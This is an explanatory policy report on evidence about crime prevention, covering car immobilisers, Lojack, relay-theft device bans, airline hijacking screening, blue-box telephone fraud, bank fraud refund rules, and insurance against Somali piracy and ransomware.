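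van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this rule to measure the device's effect in the Netherlands. A simple comparison of cars with and without immobilisers would be misleading, because the protected cars are also newer, and a car's age affects its risk of theft. The EU rule helped because it depended on when a manufacturer built a car, and not on whether its owner was worried about theft. The share of new Dutch cars with the device rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998.

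They took Dutch records of stolen cars from 1995 to 2008 and studied 24 common models. For each model, age and calendar year, they calculated the share of cars that thieves took. They then estimated this equation:

ln(theft rate) = β × (share of cars with an immobiliser) + effects of calendar year, age, model and year of manufacture

The last four terms remove differences unrelated to the immobiliser, such as a year with many thefts or a model that thieves prefer. Manufacturers fitted the device to different models in different years between 1995 and 1998, so the equation can separate its effect, β, from the general improvement in cars over time.

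Immobilisers cut a car's risk of theft by 72 percent. Older cars without the device had a 26 percent higher risk once protected versions were on the market, which is evidence that thieves switched to them, although the estimate is imprecise. Subtracting the second figure from the first gave a net reduction of 46 percent. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), reports a smaller reduction of 40 percent after displacement. It also estimates that preventing one theft meant fitting the device to 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in all, and concludes that the requirement was worth its cost.

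The displacement was temporary, because owners eventually scrapped their unprotected cars. Motorcycle theft was already falling and continued to fall, so there was no sign that car thieves had switched to motorcycles in large numbers. However, the sample covered ordinary passenger cars and left out sports and luxury models, which attract more professional thieves.

The Dutch experience also shows why a government might require hardening instead of leaving it to buyers. Immobilisers came on the market in Europe and the United States in about 1990. Twenty years later, almost 90 percent of Dutch cars had one, but only about a third of American cars did. Any one driver is unlikely to have a car stolen, and many people take precautions only after a loss. The European rule limited what manufacturers could sell, but cars could still do everything they had done before.

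### Hidden tracking devices

Lojack, which first went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986, is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports the car stolen, police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have a transmitter, so a thief has to assume that any car might have one.

In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied car theft as Lojack reached different American cities in different years. Theft fell sharply in central cities and less in the rest of the state. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) summarises their main estimate as one fewer theft a year for every three devices installed in central cities. At that rate, 2,000 devices among 100,000 cars would prevent about 670 thefts a year, mostly of cars without one.

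This large effect is plausible because one tracked car can lead police to a whole criminal business. In Los Angeles, Lojack helped police break up 53 "chop shops", where criminals dismantled stolen cars for parts. Police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars that had the device, compared with about 60 percent of stolen cars generally.

Car theft fell by half in Boston after Lojack arrived, but Lojack may not have caused the whole drop. The company may have moved sooner into cities with unusually bad theft, and unusually high crime often falls back anyway. Other crimes did not change appreciably, though, so a general decline in crime is a less likely explanation.

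Too few people bought the device because its protection was shared. Ayres and Levitt calculated that the buyer received less than 10 percent of the total benefit, and that the benefit to society of an extra device in a high-crime area was as much as 15 times its cost. Insurers' discounts were too small to make up the difference.

The same device had a different effect in Mexico. Ford installed Lojack in some new models in some states and advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) found that thefts of those cars fell by about 55 percent, but that most of the thefts moved to cars without Lojack in neighbouring states, especially the same Ford models. It found no significant change in more distant states.

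| Device and country | Could thieves tell which cars had it? | Equipped cars | Other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immobiliser, Netherlands | Partly, from a car's age and model | 72% lower theft risk | 26% higher risk for older cars |
| Lojack, United States | No | Same fall in risk as other cars nearby | Large fall in central cities |
| Lojack, Mexico | Yes, from Ford's advertising | About 55% lower theft risk | More thefts in neighbouring states |

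Displacement thus depended on what thieves knew as well as on how well the device worked. Offenders can avoid visibly protected targets and choose others, whereas hidden protection makes every target less attractive.

### Electronic theft and bans on the tools

The first immobilisers that met the European standard were almost impossible to defeat, so thieves stole keys from homes, restaurants and changing rooms. After about ten years, some learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. Keyless entry, which unlocks a car when its fob is nearby, also made relay attacks possible. Two thieves use radio equipment to pick up the signal of a fob inside the owner's house and pass it to the car outside, which opens and starts as if the fob were there.

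The tracking firm Tracker reported that 97 percent of the stolen cars it recovered in 2024 had been taken without the fob, according to GB News' *New driving laws will crack down on keyless car thefts*. This figure covers only cars fitted with Tracker's devices. Those cars are probably newer and more valuable than average, so the share for all stolen cars could be much lower.

Britain responded by restricting the thieves' tools. Using a relay or signal jammer to steal a car was already illegal, but possessing one was not, according to Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last*. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April 2026, bans electronic devices used in vehicle theft. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) lists offences of possessing, importing, making, adapting or supplying them, with up to five years in prison.

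The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* includes a defence for people with a lawful reason, such as locksmiths, mechanics and security researchers. Under section 150, the accused needs only to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Auto Express reported that the ban was already in force, but in July 2026 the law firm DWF still listed the device measures as not yet in force, so there were no results to assess.

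Since 29 June 2026, another part of the act has allowed police to enter premises without a warrant to seize stolen goods that they have located electronically. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the power is for cases where someone could move or destroy the goods before officers obtained a warrant. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about cars in *Carroll*.

A ban of this kind works best when the device has few lawful uses. In February 2024, the Canadian government announced plans to ban tools such as the Flipper Zero, a pocket-sized radio device popular with security researchers. Researchers and the manufacturer objected that it had many lawful uses and was poorly suited to stealing modern cars. The government narrowed its plan to illegitimate uses, and Parliament later made it an offence to possess or distribute devices for car theft. Carmakers can also block theft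 by radio device, using key fobs that stop transmitting when still or that measure their distance from the car.

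## When did network operators pay to make crime harder?

For years, airlines, telephone companies and banks did less than they could have to make crime harder on their networks. American airlines began searching every passenger in 1973 because the government ordered them to. The telephone company knew for 15 years how people were making free calls before it began replacing the equipment that made this possible, and it had other reasons for doing so. Banks took more care over fraud when the law made them refund its victims. In all these cases, ordinary customers could keep using the network.

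### Why airlines resisted screening

On 1 May 1961 a hijacker diverted a National Airlines flight from Miami to Cuba, the first recorded hijacking of an American airliner. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted 8 hijackings of American aircraft from 1961 to 1967, including failed attempts, and 124 from 1968 to 1972. In 1969, 96 percent of the hijackers were trying to reach Cuba. Crews generally obeyed them, and Cuba usually sent the aircraft and passengers back. The airline therefore lost some fuel and had a plane delayed, while the passengers bore the fear and most of the danger.

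Searching every passenger would have cost money and slowed every trip. The government set air fares at the time, so airlines competed largely on convenience, and an airline that searched people might have lost them to one that did not. According to *The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013), the airlines had enough influence in Washington to block any measure that might inconvenience customers. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened a task force on hijacking in February 1969, it needed a solution most travellers would not notice.

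The FAA's chief psychologist, John Dailey, went through more than seventy hijackings and recorded how the hijackers dressed, where they lived and when they travelled. This work led to a profile of about a dozen characteristics, such as buying a one-way ticket and paying in cash. Airlines then used weapon detectors only on passengers who matched it. Reason's *Skyjackings Like the Egypt Air Takeover Tuesday Were Once Common* describes a popular suggestion to build a copy of Havana's airport in Florida and land hijacked planes there, which would have bothered passengers even less than selective screening.

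Hijackings became more expensive for airlines after November 1971, when a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom. Seventeen others tried to copy him, demanding more than $300,000 on average. All failed, but airlines now had their own money at risk. Pilots also wanted more protection and held a one-day international strike in June 1972.

In November 1972, three men hijacked a Southern Airways plane over Alabama and threatened to crash it into a nuclear plant. Hijacking now endangered people on the ground, who had no say in how much risk airlines and passengers accepted. Within a month the FAA ordered airlines to search all passengers and their hand luggage from 5 January 1973. From 5 February it also required a police officer at every checkpoint.

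The same month, the United States and Cuba signed an agreement to treat hijacking as a crime and to either return hijackers or put them on trial. Landes dates the agreement to 15 February, while *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) gives 3 February.

### What the 1973 measures did

There was only one hijacking of an American airliner in 1973, and there were ten more in the next three years. Landes estimated how many there would have been without universal screening. He related the number of hijackings in each quarter to a hijacker's chance of capture, the chance that a captured hijacker went to prison, and the length of sentences. He fitted this equation to data up to the end of 1972 and used it to predict later hijackings, assuming that the chance of capture stayed at its 1972 level. The equation predicted 52 to 71 hijackings by the autumn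 of 1976, but only 11 occurred, so the new measures apparently prevented 41 to 60. His summary gives the upper figure as 67.

Landes tested whether hijacking was a fad that was ending anyway by adding foreign hijackings to the equation, since a worldwide fad should have made American and foreign hijackings rise and fall together. The two did move together, but the chance of capture still mattered much more. Halving foreign hijackings in the peak years of 1968–1972 would have been associated with about 19 to 23 fewer hijackings in the United States. Raising the average chance of capture from 45 to 80 percent would have prevented 68 to 78.

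Screening was expensive for each hijacking it prevented. Landes put its net cost from 1973 to 1976 at $194 million in 1974 dollars, or $3.2 million to $9.3 million per hijacking prevented, depending on the estimate and on how much credit the Cuban agreement deserves. Screening cost about 26 cents per passenger and lowered the chance of being on a hijacked flight by 1.2 to 3.4 in a million. It was therefore worth the money if a hijacking did the average passenger at least $77,000 to $219,000 of harm, depending on the estimate. These figures leave out the time passengers spent in queues, which would weaken the case for screening, and any harm to people on the ground, which would strengthen it.

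Dugan and colleagues used a larger set of data, covering 826 attempts around the world from 1947 to 1985. They measured the number of days from each attempt to the next, Y, and estimated what made the next one come sooner or later:

h(Y) = λ₀(Y) × exp(β₁ × policies + β₂ × hijacker's purpose + β₃ × context)

Here h is the hazard, the rate at which a new attempt occurs, and λ₀ is its underlying level. The context includes whether recent hijackings had succeeded. A negative β₁ means attempts became less frequent once a policy was in force. For flights from American airports, the coefficient for the measures of early 1973 was −1.598. Since exp(−1.598) is about 0.20, the rate was about 80 percent lower than the model would otherwise predict. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

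| Type of attempt | Change in rate after early 1973 |
|---|---|
| All | 61% lower |
| From American airports | 80% lower |
| From other airports | 48% lower |
| Diverted to Cuba | 62% lower |
| Not terrorist | 63% lower |
| Terrorist | 47% lower, but not statistically significant |

The estimated chance that a hijacking attempt on a flight from an American airport would succeed also fell from 30 to 5 percent. This probably discouraged further attempts, because hijackings became more frequent after a run of successes. Dugan and colleagues concluded that the measures did not deter terrorists, but their evidence is weak. The data included only 123 terrorist hijackings, and the difference between terrorists and other hijackers could easily have been due to chance.

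The results cannot separate the effect of screening from that of the agreement with Cuba. Universal screening, the agreement and the police officers at checkpoints all began within about six weeks, so Dugan and colleagues had to treat them as a single change. Using the exact date of each measure would have helped little, because there were hardly any American hijackings afterwards to compare.

Landes thought the agreement probably contributed little to the fall in hijackings, because by 1972 only a quarter of hijackers were heading for Cuba. Later events mostly support him. After Cuba ended the agreement in 1977, American hijackings stayed well below their 1969 peak of 39, though they rose to 20 in 1980, when some Cuban refugees who wanted to go home threatened crews with petrol, which metal detectors can't find. But the threat of punishment in Cuba had mattered earlier. Attempts to divert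 planes there fell by about a third after Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970.

In January 1972 the FAA had told airlines to screen passengers more strictly, but let them choose among methods that included the behavioural profile and identity checks. Dugan and colleagues found no reduction in hijackings from American airports after this earlier rule. They suggest that potential hijackers were less likely to notice it than metal detectors and police officers. Letting airlines choose the method may also have weakened the rule, because they wanted to avoid inconvenience.

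### Free calls on the telephone network

AT&T's Bell System, which ran most American telephones, lost money to telephone fraud and controlled the equipment that could stop it. Its long-distance network carried control signals on the same channel as speech. Exchanges used audible tones to signal to each other that a line was idle or which number to connect, and the equipment could not distinguish these tones from identical ones played by a caller. With a device called a blue box, a caller could start a call to a toll-free number, play tones that made a distant exchange connect the call to a different number, and pay nothing. Bell's engineers had described the signals in a technical journal available in university libraries.

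The company found its first blue box in 1961. Students and hobbyists built many of them, but bookmakers also bought them, partly because calls made with them left no proper billing record.

Bell responded with surveillance and prosecution. From late 1964 to 1970, a secret programme called Greenstar sampled about 33 million long-distance calls for suspicious tones and recorded at least 1.5 million of them. Prosecutors used the 1952 wire fraud law against blue-box users, and several states also made it a crime to possess or sell the devices. There were probably a few hundred convictions at most, so the surveillance affected far more innocent callers than offenders. The public learned about it only in 1975, from a newspaper. Congress had already limited the practice in 1968, when it allowed telephone companies to intercept calls to protect their property but barred random monitoring except for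 quality checks.

Telephones themselves remained unrestricted. Almost every household and business relied on them, and anyone with some electrical skill could make the tones with ordinary parts. In 1968, while the weakness was still there, American regulators made the network more open by striking down Bell's rule against attaching other companies' equipment to its lines.

In 1976 AT&T began moving control signals onto a separate data channel. Callers could still play the old tones on a converted line, but only the person at the other end would hear them, because sounds on the speech channel no longer controlled the exchange. This removed the opportunity completely, without anyone having to identify an offender. Converting most of the long-distance network took about a decade because the equipment at both ends of each line had to change. An exchange in Wawina, Minnesota, kept the old system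 until 2006.

Fraud was only one reason for the change. The separate channel also connected calls faster, used lines more efficiently and made new services possible. The loss from fraud was probably small compared with the cost of replacing so much equipment, which would explain why the company didn't act sooner even though it bore the loss itself. A free call on an idle line costs almost nothing to carry, and some blue-box users would never have paid for their calls. An operator that bears the losses from crime may therefore still reasonably tolerate some of it.

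Telephone fraud continued after the blue box. Some offenders used stolen calling-card numbers, and others broke into companies' switchboards and placed calls through them. The telephone company usually billed the switchboard's owner for those calls, so the owner had a stronger reason than the telephone company to secure the switchboard.

### Who pays for a disputed card payment

In the late 1960s American banks posted millions of credit cards to people who had not asked for them. Thieves stole cards from the mail, and some people received bills for purchases on cards they had never seen. In October 1970 Congress banned unsolicited cards and limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, or nothing once the cardholder had reported the card missing. If a cardholder disputed a payment as unauthorised, the issuer had to prove that the cardholder had authorised it.

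Issuers were well placed to prevent this kind of fraud because they decided how to deliver cards and could refuse suspicious purchases. In the 1970s they built electronic systems for approving purchases, although the rapid growth of card payments would have given them a reason to do so even without fraud.

A separate law of 1978 covered electronic withdrawals from bank accounts, including those at cash machines. Customers who reported a lost card within two business days could lose at most $50, but the limit rose to $500 for those who waited longer. They could lose more if they left unauthorised withdrawals on a statement unreported for over 60 days. The law put most of the cost on the bank but gave customers a reason to be careful and to report losses quickly.

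In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the computer scientist Ross Anderson compared this system with the British one and traced the difference partly to an American case, *Judd v. Citibank*. A customer disputed withdrawals from her account, and the bank argued that she must have made them because its machines were secure. The court would not automatically accept the machine's record over a credible witness. British banks could still use Citibank's argument, and Anderson and Moore later wrote that this encouraged their staff to be careless.

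In one of Anderson's British examples, a bank clerk issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. When she complained, the bank did not believe her, and it discovered the theft only because the clerk confessed. If the bank had been required to refund her £8,600, it would have had a financial reason to check its own records.

American customers could have abused the refund rule by disputing withdrawals they had made themselves. Anderson reported an estimate that such false claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. British law moved towards the American position in 2009, when, under new regulations, a record of a card's use was no longer necessarily enough to prove that the customer had authorised a payment.

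Liability works less well when the party that pays for fraud does not control the equipment. American card issuers bore much of the cost of counterfeiting, but shops had to buy the terminals that could read more secure chip cards. Shops had little reason to do so until October 2015, when the card networks began charging a shop for counterfeit fraud if the card had a chip and the shop could not read it. Britain had made a similar change ten years earlier.

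### Refunds for bank transfer scams

Card rules generally protect customers from payments they did not authorise. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks the customer into sending the money, for example by posing as a seller or an investment adviser. The bank's security checks may work properly and still not stop the payment, because the real customer is making it.

British customers lost £460 million to these scams in 2023. Some banks had agreed to a voluntary refund code, but a victim's chance of a refund depended heavily on the bank. Payment Expert (2026) reported that refund rates among the 14 largest banking groups differed by up to 61 percentage points. Banks that received stolen money also had little financial reason to stop criminals opening accounts with them.

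Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most victims of domestic transfer scams up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. A firm may deduct up to £100 from a claim and can refuse a customer who was particularly careless, but neither exception applies to vulnerable customers. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. The scheme does not cover international transfers or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

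The rule gave firms a direct reason to spend money on prevention. In Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, one firm outside the voluntary code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". The firm's chief executive led a review of fraud controls, and the firm added machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer checks on incoming money. Other firms said they would have strengthened their controls anyway, but that the rule had sped up the work.

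Official and industry figures appear to differ on whether fraud then fell, mainly because they count different things. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) tracks claims that the scheme covers, while UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, also counts business and international payments. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) has the newest industry figures.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
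|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics | Domestic scam payments, by date of payment | 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023 |
| Payment Systems Regulator | Eligible claims closed by March 2026 | 88% of losses refunded |
| UK Finance | All transfer scams, by date the bank closed the claim | Losses up 19% in 2025 |
| Business Quarter, from UK Finance data | The same | Losses up 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million |

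Frontier's 21 percent amounts to £73 million a year. To make the two periods comparable, Frontier counted only scams that victims had reported within six months. UK Finance objects that counting by payment date misses many investment and romance scams, because victims often take much longer to realise what has happened. This is a fair objection to using the estimate for those scams. But if losses are counted by the date a claim closed, the 2025 figures include some payments made before the rule existed.

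Frontier had no firms outside the scheme to compare with, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Its best evidence is that fraud fell most where the rule created the largest new cost. Among the five firms that had been receiving the most scam money relative to their payments, that rate fell by 52 to 94 percent, while among the five receiving the least it fell by 23 percent at most. This pattern is evidence that the rule reduced fraud, but not proof, because unusually high rates often fall back anyway and firms with weak controls had more room to improve.

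Some of the fraud may also have moved to international transfers, which the scheme doesn't cover. Losses from scams using them rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier estimated that the rule costs firms £44 million to £56 million a year, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If all £39 million of the international increase had moved from domestic transfers, the rule would have reduced fraud by only £34 million, less than it costs firms. Frontier could not estimate how much had moved, and it argued that domestic fraud would probably have grown without the rule, which would make the true benefit larger.

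### Did refunds make customers careless?

The results so far give little support to two warnings banks gave while the regulator was preparing the rule: that customers who expected a refund would take less care, and that some people would invent scams to claim money. Firms rejected 3 percent of claims for lack of care over the first 18 months and 2 percent in the first quarter of 2026. According to Frontier, they rejected 0.5 percent of claims by value because the customer had made up the scam. The Payment Systems Regulator found no evidence of "reckless consumer behaviour".

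Rejected claims are a poor measure of carelessness, though. Firms told Frontier that the standard of care was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm used it to reject more than a quarter of its cases, while others never did. A few firms also suspected that invented claims had increased but could not prove it. These difficulties may partly explain the low rejection rates.

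Customers' awareness of the policy provides better evidence. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 percent of consumers knew about it, and people are unlikely to become careless because of a refund they have never heard of. The policy is therefore less likely to have caused much carelessness by then, but the prediction has not been fully tested, because customers may behave differently once most of them know about the policy. Even then, they would still face the distress of a scam and the risk that the bank would refuse to pay.

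The recent increase in cases also doesn't settle whether refunds make customers careless. UK Finance recorded 138,345 transfer scam cases in the first half of 2026, 25 percent more than a year earlier. About 69 percent were purchase scams, which victims usually discover quickly when the goods fail to arrive, so delayed reporting probably explains little of the increase. But eligible claims under the scheme were fairly steady, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were 6 percent lower than in the third quarter of 2025. If refunds were making customers careless, the increase should have appeared among the payments that qualify for them. Which? (2026) instead reported sharp increases in international transfers and transfers within the same bank, which the scheme does not cover.

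The banks' stronger objection is that they are paying for crimes that begin on other companies' networks. UK Finance traced 58 percent of cases in the first half of 2026 to online platforms and 16 percent to telecommunications networks. Each accounted for a third of the money lost. A bank can delay a suspicious payment, but a platform may be able to prevent the fraud at the lowest cost if it can remove a fraudulent advertisement before anyone responds. Apart from a ban on devices that send scam texts in bulk, Britain has mostly relied on making these companies improve their own controls. UK Finance wants the communications regulator, Ofcom, to impose stronger duties on high-risk advertising platforms, and has proposed that technology and telecommunications companies help pay for fraud prevention.

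## When did insurance reduce crime, and when did it only spread the cost?

An insurer usually cannot prevent the crimes it covers, whereas a bank that must refund fraud victims can improve its own controls. Insurance therefore reduces crime only if insurers get their customers to take precautions. Insurers got owners of ships sailing off Somalia and firms facing ransomware to take some precautions, but they also paid ransoms that kept both crimes profitable. Many insurers have either excluded losses caused by AI or left it unclear whether they would pay for them.

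### How an insurer can change what its customers do

The price of insurance can affect whether owners take precautions against crime. In a hypothetical example, a warehouse has a 4 percent chance each year of a burglary that costs $500,000, an average loss of $20,000 a year. An alarm costs $6,000 a year and halves the risk. An uninsured owner would buy it, because it reduces losses by an average of $10,000 a year. A fully insured owner with a fixed premium would have no financial reason to buy it.

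Suppose the insurer makes the owner pay the first $100,000 of any loss. The alarm now saves the owner $2,000 a year, which is still too little to justify buying it. But it also saves the insurer $8,000 a year, and if the insurer takes that amount off the premium, the owner gains $10,000 a year and buys the alarm. The discount works only if the insurer can check that the alarm is installed and switched on.

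Insurers can also refuse to cover a customer who lacks certain precautions. They see claims from thousands of customers, so they can learn which precautions work, even against crimes that any one firm rarely experiences. Car insurers' theft bureaus pooled such records. An insurer that has paid a claim for stolen goods usually gains the right to them, so it has a reason to help find them.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance causes. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, but the article includes many cases where insurers failed. One common reason is competition, because if an insurer pays to find out how to prevent a crime, its rivals can copy the method and charge less. Trout finds that insurers owned by their customers, and those that specialise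 in one industry, tend to do more to prevent losses.

### How insurance can fail

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss, as when an owner skips the alarm because the insurer will pay. Liability insurance has another weakness, because an insurer can save money by making its customer harder to sue instead of safer. Trout cites research that found cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about attacks.

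Insurance also depends on losses being mostly independent. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will almost never have more than 20. If all the firms run the same faulty software, the insurer may have no claims for 99 years and then 1,000 at once. The average is the same, but the insurer needs $1 billion in the bad year, a hundred times its annual premiums if they are set at the average loss.

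Poor data makes this worse, because an insurer may not know that its customers share a weakness. Insurers have few past claims to learn from when a crime is new, and criminals change their methods in response to precautions.

In kidnapping and extortion cases, the insurer's money can also go to the criminal. A kidnapper who expects an insurer to pay may demand more or look for insured victims. Insurers at Lloyd's of London have limited this problem by requiring customers to keep their cover secret and by using experienced negotiators who bargain slowly. Trout reports that scholars consider it critical that only a few insurers sell this cover. If one insurer overpaid, kidnappers would demand more from the others' customers, and a small group can more easily agree not to overpay.

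### Somali piracy

Somali pirates mostly captured ships for ransom. They approached in small, fast boats, climbed aboard with ladders and held the ship and crew near the Somali coast, often for months. The table's first four columns use counts from the International Maritime Bureau (IMB), a shipping industry body that collects reports of attacks. The cost estimates are from Oceans Beyond Piracy, an American research project whose first estimate was for 2010.

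| Year | Attacks, including failed ones | Ships hijacked | Share of attacks that succeeded | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 111 | 42 | 38% | – |
| 2009 | 218 | 47 | 22% | – |
| 2010 | 219 | 49 | 22% | $7–12 billion |
| 2011 | 237 | 28 | 12% | $6.6–6.9 billion |
| 2012 | 75 | 14 | 19% | $5.7–6.1 billion |
| 2013 | 15 | 2 | 13% | $3.0–3.2 billion |

Pirates received about $160 million in ransoms in 2011, or some 2 percent of this money. Shipowners spent far more on fuel to sail faster, because fast ships are harder to board. They also paid for guards, equipment, longer routes and insurance, while governments paid for warships. Costs fell more slowly than attacks because most of these precautions continued after the pirates had largely stopped.

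Insurers treated piracy in these waters much like a war risk. In May 2008 a committee of London underwriters added the Gulf of Aden to its list of dangerous waters, and it later added much of the Indian Ocean. Owners sending a ship through a listed area had to tell their insurer and usually pay an extra premium for the trip. A premium of 0.1 percent of the ship's value, for example, would be $50,000 for a $50 million ship. Some insurers charged less if the ship had armed guards. Higher charges from insurers and private security firms also made shipping along Africa's Indian Ocean coast more expensive, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

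From 2009, shipping organisations published Best Management Practices, which advised crews to report their position to naval centres, travel fast, post lookouts, fit razor wire and prepare a secure room to wait for help in. Warships from the European Union, NATO and several other countries began patrolling in 2008 and 2009, and ships could sail through the Gulf of Aden along a protected corridor. Many governments at first opposed private armed guards, but Britain began allowing them on its ships in late 2011, and their use spread quickly.

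The timing gives some evidence that armed guards mattered most. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38 to 22 percent in 2009, when the patrols and the first recommendations began. But the number of attacks kept rising until 2011, as pirates used captured ships as bases and moved into the Indian Ocean, where warships were too far apart to protect every ship. Attacks fell by two thirds in 2012, after guards had become common. Pirates never captured a ship with an armed private team aboard during those years. They often could not tell from a distance which ships had guards, so the guards may also have protected ships without them, as hidden trackers in some cars protected other cars.

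This makes armed guards the most likely cause of the final fall, but the evidence can't separate their effect from those of other changes. Navies also became more aggressive, stopping pirate boats near the coast and, in May 2012, destroying equipment on a Somali beach, and many countries prosecuted pirates. RUSI's *Somali Piracy in 2026 is Not Just a Resurgence* (2026), from a British defence think tank, attributes the fall to the combination of navies, guards and recommended precautions.

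Insurance's contribution is even harder to measure. The extra premium gave owners a reason to avoid the area or pay for guards, but they already had strong reasons to protect their ships and crews. Insurers also depended on governments. In *The Government Behind Insurance Governance* (2022), Baker and Shortland describe three ways governments keep risks insurable: they regulate the risky activity, pay to reduce the risk, and share the losses. The naval patrols were an example of the second.

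Nobody seriously considered closing these waters to private ships. The ships were the victims, and the pirates' boats were much like those of local fishermen. The shipping industry could also afford to tolerate the crime. About 20,000 ships a year passed through the Gulf of Aden, so even in 2010 the chance of a hijacking on one trip was well below 1 percent. Each attack threatened one ship, so insurers' losses were largely independent of one another. Owners could pass the cost on across a very large volume of trade, or send a ship around southern Africa if the risk became too expensive. These figures leave out the harm to seafarers, however, as pirates held hundreds of them captive and tortured some.

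### The return of piracy in 2026

Somali pirates hijacked only three commercial ships between mid-2012 and the start of 2026, according to RUSI. In January 2023 shipping organisations removed the high-risk area they had designated in the Indian Ocean, and many owners cut their spending on protection. Pirates seized six commercial ships between late April and September 2026, and still held four of them, with more than 60 seafarers, when RUSI published its account on 23 September.

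Xinhua's *Int'l maritime body urges vigilance amid resurgence of Somalia piracy* (2026) reports that the IMB counted eight hijackings from January to September, though that count may include other kinds of vessel. The IMB linked Somali pirates to 94 percent of crew members taken hostage worldwide. MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026) reports 13 incidents in the first seven months of the year, up from 5 in all of 2025 but still far below the more than 200 a year from 2009 to 2011.

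None of the ships that pirates hijacked in 2026 had armed guards, but this is only weak evidence that guards work, because if few ships carry guards, most victims will lack them anyway. Warships had also left for other conflicts, and gCaptain's *Piracy Observer Says Somali Incidents Rising as Navies Stretched* (2026) describes naval forces as spread thin. RUSI adds that higher oil prices, calm seas and more traffic near Somalia made hijacking more attractive. Conditions on land had changed little since the first wave. The earlier measures had made piracy unprofitable without removing the reasons people turned to it, so they worked only as long as they were kept up.

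### Cyber insurance and ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Insurers began selling cover for computer attacks in the late 1990s, at first with low limits and many exclusions. By the late 2010s the business was profitable and insurers were competing for customers, often assessing applicants with a short questionnaire about security.

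The usual measure of an insurer's results is the loss ratio, the claims it pays divided by the premiums it collects. Insurers generally aim for 40 to 60 percent, since premiums must also cover other expenses. Trout puts the American cyber insurance ratio at 32.4 percent in 2017, even though two worldwide attacks that year, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion in insured losses. In 2020 and 2021 the ratio rose to about two thirds, largely because of ransomware.

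Insurers responded by raising prices and demanding better security. The broker Marsh reported that the price of American cyber insurance more than doubled in the year to late 2021. Many insurers refused to cover firms that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. They also asked for backups that an attacker could not reach, and limited how much they would pay for ransomware losses.

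Loss ratios and premiums have since returned to roughly their earlier levels. Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 mainly to the pandemic, when firms moved to remote work faster than they could secure it. If that is right, some of the later improvement would have happened without insurers' demands.

Other evidence also suggests that victims became better prepared. Coveware, a company that negotiates with attackers, reported that 85 percent of its clients paid ransoms in early 2019, but only about 25 percent did in late 2024. Better backups, which insurers had demanded, are a likely reason, but police operations and distrust of the attackers probably also contributed. Coveware's clients are also not a representative sample.

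The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, accepts that market conditions may weaken insurers' influence on customers' security. When premiums fall and insurers compete for business, a strict insurer can lose customers to one that asks fewer questions.

### Do insured victims pay more?

*Insurance and Ransomware* (Schneier, 2021) quotes a 2021 research paper that described criticism that insurers were helping victims pay ransoms and that these payments "add fuel to the fire". Paying can be cheaper for both the insurer and the customer, for example if the ransom is $500,000 and rebuilding the systems would cost $2 million. But the money then helps the attackers pursue other victims, who may have a different insurer or none.

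The evidence suggests that insurance affects the size of ransom payments more than their number. RUSI (2023) found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay. Dutch researchers led by Tom Meurs studied several hundred attacks, most of them reported to the police, and found no clear effect of insurance on whether victims paid. Among victims who did pay, they estimated that those with insurance paid about 2.8 times as much as those without. Insured firms tend to be larger, and attackers demand more from larger firms, so even a careful statistical comparison may not isolate the effect of insurance.

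Ransomware attackers can also search the victim's files for its insurance policy and set their demand accordingly, which kidnappers usually can't do. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* compares the kidnap and ransomware insurance markets. Kidnap insurers' methods are difficult to copy in ransomware cases because secrecy is harder to maintain, many more insurers sell the cover, and a firm that loses money every hour its systems are down can't easily bargain for weeks.

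### Britain's planned ban on ransom payments

A ban on ransom payments is meant to remove the attacker's income. Italy tried something similar in 1991, when it began freezing the assets of kidnap victims' families. Kidnappings declined, but it is unclear how much the law contributed, because police had also become better at catching the gangs and families had reason to hide kidnappings from the authorities. North Carolina and Florida have barred public bodies from paying ransomware demands since 2022.

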